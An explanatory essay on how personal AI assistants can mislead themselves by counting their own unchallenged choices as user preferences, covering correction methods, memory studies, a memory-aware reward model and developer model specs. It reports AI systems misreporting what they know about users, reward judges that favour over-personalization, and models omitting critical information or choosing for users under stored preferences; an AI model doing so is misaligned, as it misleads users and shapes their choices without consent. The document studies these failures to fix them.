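| 1 in 2 | 75% |
| 19 in 20 | 97% |

If a user never objects to the assistant's guesses, their silence about a guess is no evidence that it was right, but if they object to almost every mistake, their silence is nearly as good evidence as an order they placed themselves.

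The assistant can also use the number of objections to estimate how many of its guesses were wrong. Suppose the person objects to four of 40 weekly dinners, and the assistant knows that they object to about one wrong dinner in four. That implies about 16 wrong dinners and 24 right ones, so about 60% were right. An assistant that counted silence as approval would have counted 36 as right, or 90%.

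It is hard to measure how often people object when a guess is wrong. The assistant could occasionally ask someone the next day whether they had wanted Thai food, then compare the answers with the complaints. But people are more likely to complain about a large mistake than a small one, and they may not notice a mistake at all, like most people in Zheng and colleagues' pilot. Until an assistant has measured the rate, it would do better to treat silence as no evidence, since the likely downside is a few unnecessary questions.

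### Correcting for what the system chose to show

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, propose a way for recommenders to learn from responses to their own recommendations without misleading themselves. Their method, CAFL, gives a response more weight if the system was unlikely to recommend that item. The basic rule is:

weight of a response = 1 / (chance that the system would recommend the item)

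Suppose the assistant orders Thai 90% of the time and Indian 10% of the time, and the person says whether they liked each dinner. Over 40 Fridays, they like 18 of 36 Thai dinners and three of four Indian ones. A simple count favours Thai by 18 to 3. The weights divide each count by the chance that the assistant orders that cuisine, so Thai scores 18 / 0.9 = 20 and Indian scores 3 / 0.1 = 30. Indian should rank higher, because the person liked three-quarters of the Indian dinners and only half of the Thai ones.

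The correction makes the result depend heavily on a few rare dinners. If the person had liked only two of the Indian meals, perhaps because the cook had a bad night, the two cuisines would have tied at 20.

The correction also requires every item to have some chance of being recommended at some point. An assistant that always orders its best guess will never get a response to Indian food that it could give extra weight to. It therefore depends on the assistant deliberately varying its orders, or on the person sometimes choosing for themselves.

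Krauth and colleagues tested CAFL only on simulated users. It predicted their ratings more accurately than a system that learned from its own recommendations without correction, but usually less accurately than one that learned from randomly chosen items. In a comparison with earlier corrections, the average squared error was 1.82 with CAFL, 1.90 with the best earlier method and 2.00 without a correction.

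That comparison included far more variety than most people would accept from a dinner assistant. Each simulated user had 1,000 possible items, and each of the 100 highest-ranked was only ten times as likely to appear as each of the other 900. Almost half the recommendations therefore came from outside the top 100.

Better evidence didn't always make recommendations more varied across users. In a simulation based on MovieLens ratings, the feedback loop made different users' recommendations more alike, and CAFL reduced the effect. In a version of the simulation in which Chaney and colleagues had found that loops make users more alike, the uncorrected system produced less similarity than a system learning from random items, and CAFL increased the similarity. Krauth and colleagues conclude that feedback can reduce similarity, and that the type of model and the amount of data may matter more.

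Even a perfect correction wouldn't answer the critics' main objection. In the causal model behind CAFL, recommendations affect ratings, and ratings affect the system's estimate of a person's tastes, but recommendations never affect the tastes themselves. Krauth and colleagues say they could extend the method to tastes that change over time. That would help a system keep up with changing tastes, but wouldn't stop it from changing them.

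### Letting old evidence fade and asking again

An assistant can also give less weight to older choices. Suppose every order loses half its weight in 26 weeks. After 40 weeks, the ten original orders count as only 3.4. If the assistant has left its own orders out, the chance of Thai becomes:

(1 + 8 × 0.344) / (5 + 10 × 0.344) = 44%

Asking a question is now worth 3.3 points instead of 2.4, and its value grows the longer the assistant goes without a real choice from the person.

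Fading does very little if the assistant still counts its own orders, because those are always the most recent. The estimate for Thai then reaches 86% after 40 automatic orders, compared with 89% without fading.

Asking at regular intervals brings in new choices, but an assistant can be slow to learn from them if it never gives older ones less weight. Suppose it asks every eighth Friday, and the person answers "Thai" the first time and "Indian" the next four times.

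| After five answers | Thai | Indian | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence keeps its full weight | 50% | 33% | Thai |
| Evidence loses half its weight in 26 weeks | 35% | 41% | Indian |

These figures are invented, and the right rate of fading is hard to know. Most of the interests tracked in *PersonaMem-v3* lasted throughout the month, so if evidence fades too quickly, the assistant will keep asking about tastes that haven't changed. Evidence of an allergy shouldn't fade at all.

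### Visible defaults and variety settings

A default is easier to question when the assistant explains it. With each order, the assistant could write, "Thai, because you picked it on eight of the ten Fridays when you chose for yourself", next to one button that changes the meal and another that stops the assistant from using the person's history. People who never open a settings page would see this too. But people tend to keep defaults even when they can see them.

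People could also choose how much variety they want. Someone might allow one new restaurant a month, or about one Friday in four. The assistant would try other options at a known rate, and CAFL could use the responses. This remedy best answers the critics because it changes what the person eats as well as what the assistant records. However, the people who most need variety may be the least likely to ask for it.

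A setting such as "one new restaurant a month" is also much easier to follow than a general wish. For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked 1,200 Americans to write instructions telling a chatbot what to personalize. The most common request, from 22%, was not to personalize for work, while 9% wanted personalization only for work. Many instructions were too vague to use, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required". People's general rules also didn't always match what they wanted for particular questions.

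### Whether people use the controls

One result from the same survey supports using personal history. Of 60 questions, "What should I make for dinner tonight?" was the one people most often wanted personalized, at 66%. In a second study, Wang and colleagues asked people to question their own ChatGPT accounts and share the answers. When asked for five cuisines, ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican to 378 of 387 people, and Ethiopian to only four.

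But even a well-designed control, such as a page for editing memories, can protect only people who know about it. In this second study, 68% of ChatGPT users didn't know that the "memory bank", the list of notes ChatGPT had saved about them, existed. Even among users with saved notes, 55% didn't know.

After looking at their saved memories, 91% of participants said they would keep using the memory feature. At the end of the study, after seeing personalized answers to a series of questions, only 26% wanted to keep personalization on. The study had no comparison group, and the later question seems to have been about personalization in general, so the drop may overstate how many people turned against memory. Still, the drop suggests that agreeing to a description of a feature is poor evidence that someone will like its effects.

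Wang and colleagues did this research in April and May 2025 with paid participants in the United States. People may know more about memory now that it is a common feature, but ChatGPT's memory has become harder to inspect because it no longer depends mainly on a list of saved notes.

Users couldn't reliably find out what information ChatGPT had about them by asking it. Among people who had put their name in its custom instructions, 39% were told that it didn't know their name. It also gave names for 36 people who hadn't entered one there, and 15 of those names were wrong. These answers came from an old model, GPT-4o mini, but the errors are a reason to show users a display that software generates directly from the stored records.

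Protecting most users therefore requires a default, such as leaving the assistant's own orders out of the count, because a settings page works only for those who find it.

### Learning when people want memory used

A company could also train assistants to use memory only when people would want it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) describes a first step, a reward model that predicts whether a person will prefer an answer that uses their memories to one that doesn't. Reward models score possible answers, and companies use the scores to train language models.

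The researchers collected the data in four steps:

1. Participants used their own ChatGPT accounts to build a profile and list recent queries, then added events from the past month.
2. For each query, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with nine relevant memories and another without any.
3. A language model selected the 15 pairs per person in which memory had made the largest well-supported difference.
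4. The participants said which answer they would rather receive, without any instruction to favour personalization.

After checks for quality, this left 821 judgments from 87 people. The table shows their preferences under three different instructions to the models.

| Instruction about memories | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only if they would clearly improve the answer | 43% | 41% | 16% |
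| Use where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

These figures show that more personalization can make an answer worse, even when the memories are the person's own. But the researchers picked pairs in which memory made a large difference, so we can't infer from the figures how people feel about memory in everyday use.

Automatic judges favoured answers that used memory far more than people did. In the cases where people had a clear preference, people chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time, and Skywork, an existing reward model, chose it 81% of the time. A company that relied on such judges could train its assistant to bring up personal history more than its users want, which would be the kind of engineering fault the defenders have in mind.

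The new model uses 12 features of each pair, such as how relevant the memories are and whether an answer assumes too much about the person. It combines them like this:

chance of preferring the answer with memory = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂

Each *x* compares the two answers on one feature, each *w* is that feature's learned weight, and *b* is a constant. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of 291 clear preferences from people who weren't in its training data, compared with 55% for always choosing the answer without memory and 58% for GPT-5.2. There may not be much room to improve, since ten people who repeated some of their judgments three days later picked the same side in only 74% of the cases where they had first felt strongly.

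The two most influential features were the number of headings and the length of the answer, neither of which relates to memory. People preferred more headings and longer answers. Without the memory features, the model was still right 67.0% of the time, 5.8 percentage points less than with them.

The researchers haven't yet used the model to train an assistant, and the model learns only from which answer people prefer at the time. A person could prefer the Thai suggestion every Friday for a year and still regret how narrow their diet had become. Training on these preferences might stop an assistant from mentioning Thai food where it doesn't belong, but wouldn't necessarily stop it from ordering Thai every week.

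### Deciding what must be said first

Cahyono tested a way to keep a stored preference from removing essential information. The model first uses the question and the relevant facts, but not the person's profile, to list one to three points the person must know. It then writes an answer that suits the profile and must include those points.

The test used a hard case where the memory described the user as anxious and fond of short answers, and the user also asked the model to keep it simple. Cahyono compared the two-stage method with a single instruction to always include important information and admit when details were missing. The table shows the share of answers that missed a critical point.

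| Model | Neutral memory | No remedy | Instruction | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

The instruction mostly made models disclose that they had left something out. The two-stage method restored more of the missing content in every model, though for Haiku the difference was too small to be reliable. It also made models less likely to choose an option for the user without explaining the trade-off. For DeepSeek, this fell from 60% to 15% of answers to questions that depended on the user's priorities. The method requires one extra call to the model. No model returned to the level it had reached with neutral memory.

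A dinner assistant could follow the same sequence. It would first list the requirements any good meal has to meet, such as the number of guests, their allergies and the budget, and only then use the person's taste to choose among the remaining restaurants. This might prevent a bad dinner for a guest with a peanut allergy, but it wouldn't prevent a run of Thai dinners, because each one could meet all the requirements.

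### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI announced the current version of its rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic take similar positions on ambiguous requests. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. This is close to the value-of-information rule without the numbers. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to seek clarification when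 a request is genuinely ambiguous.

OpenAI gives more attention to remembered preferences. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection of the Model Spec explains how memories and earlier conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that OpenAI has removed most of its detailed rules on style so that style can depend more on the user's preferences. That makes it more important that a model doesn't omit a warning because of a stored note such as "prefers short answers". Anthropic's constitution has no section on how to use stored preferences, so Claude would have to apply the constitution's general advice about understanding what people want.

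Both companies say they care about more than the immediate request. One of the new Spec's five values is strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI also commits to putting users' benefit ahead of revenue and of time on its site that doesn't benefit them. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to consider people's long-term wellbeing, and accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. This condition is close to the endorsement test for preference shaping and has the same weakness, because the assistant may already have changed what the person would endorse.

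These principles, such as being faithful to someone's intentions, don't settle how long a preference lasts, whether silence is approval, or whether 40 dinners that the model chose itself show what the person wants. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. KIberblick reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Still, either company could deal with self-confirming records by adding a rule that a model must never treat its own choice as the user's preference merely because the user didn't object.
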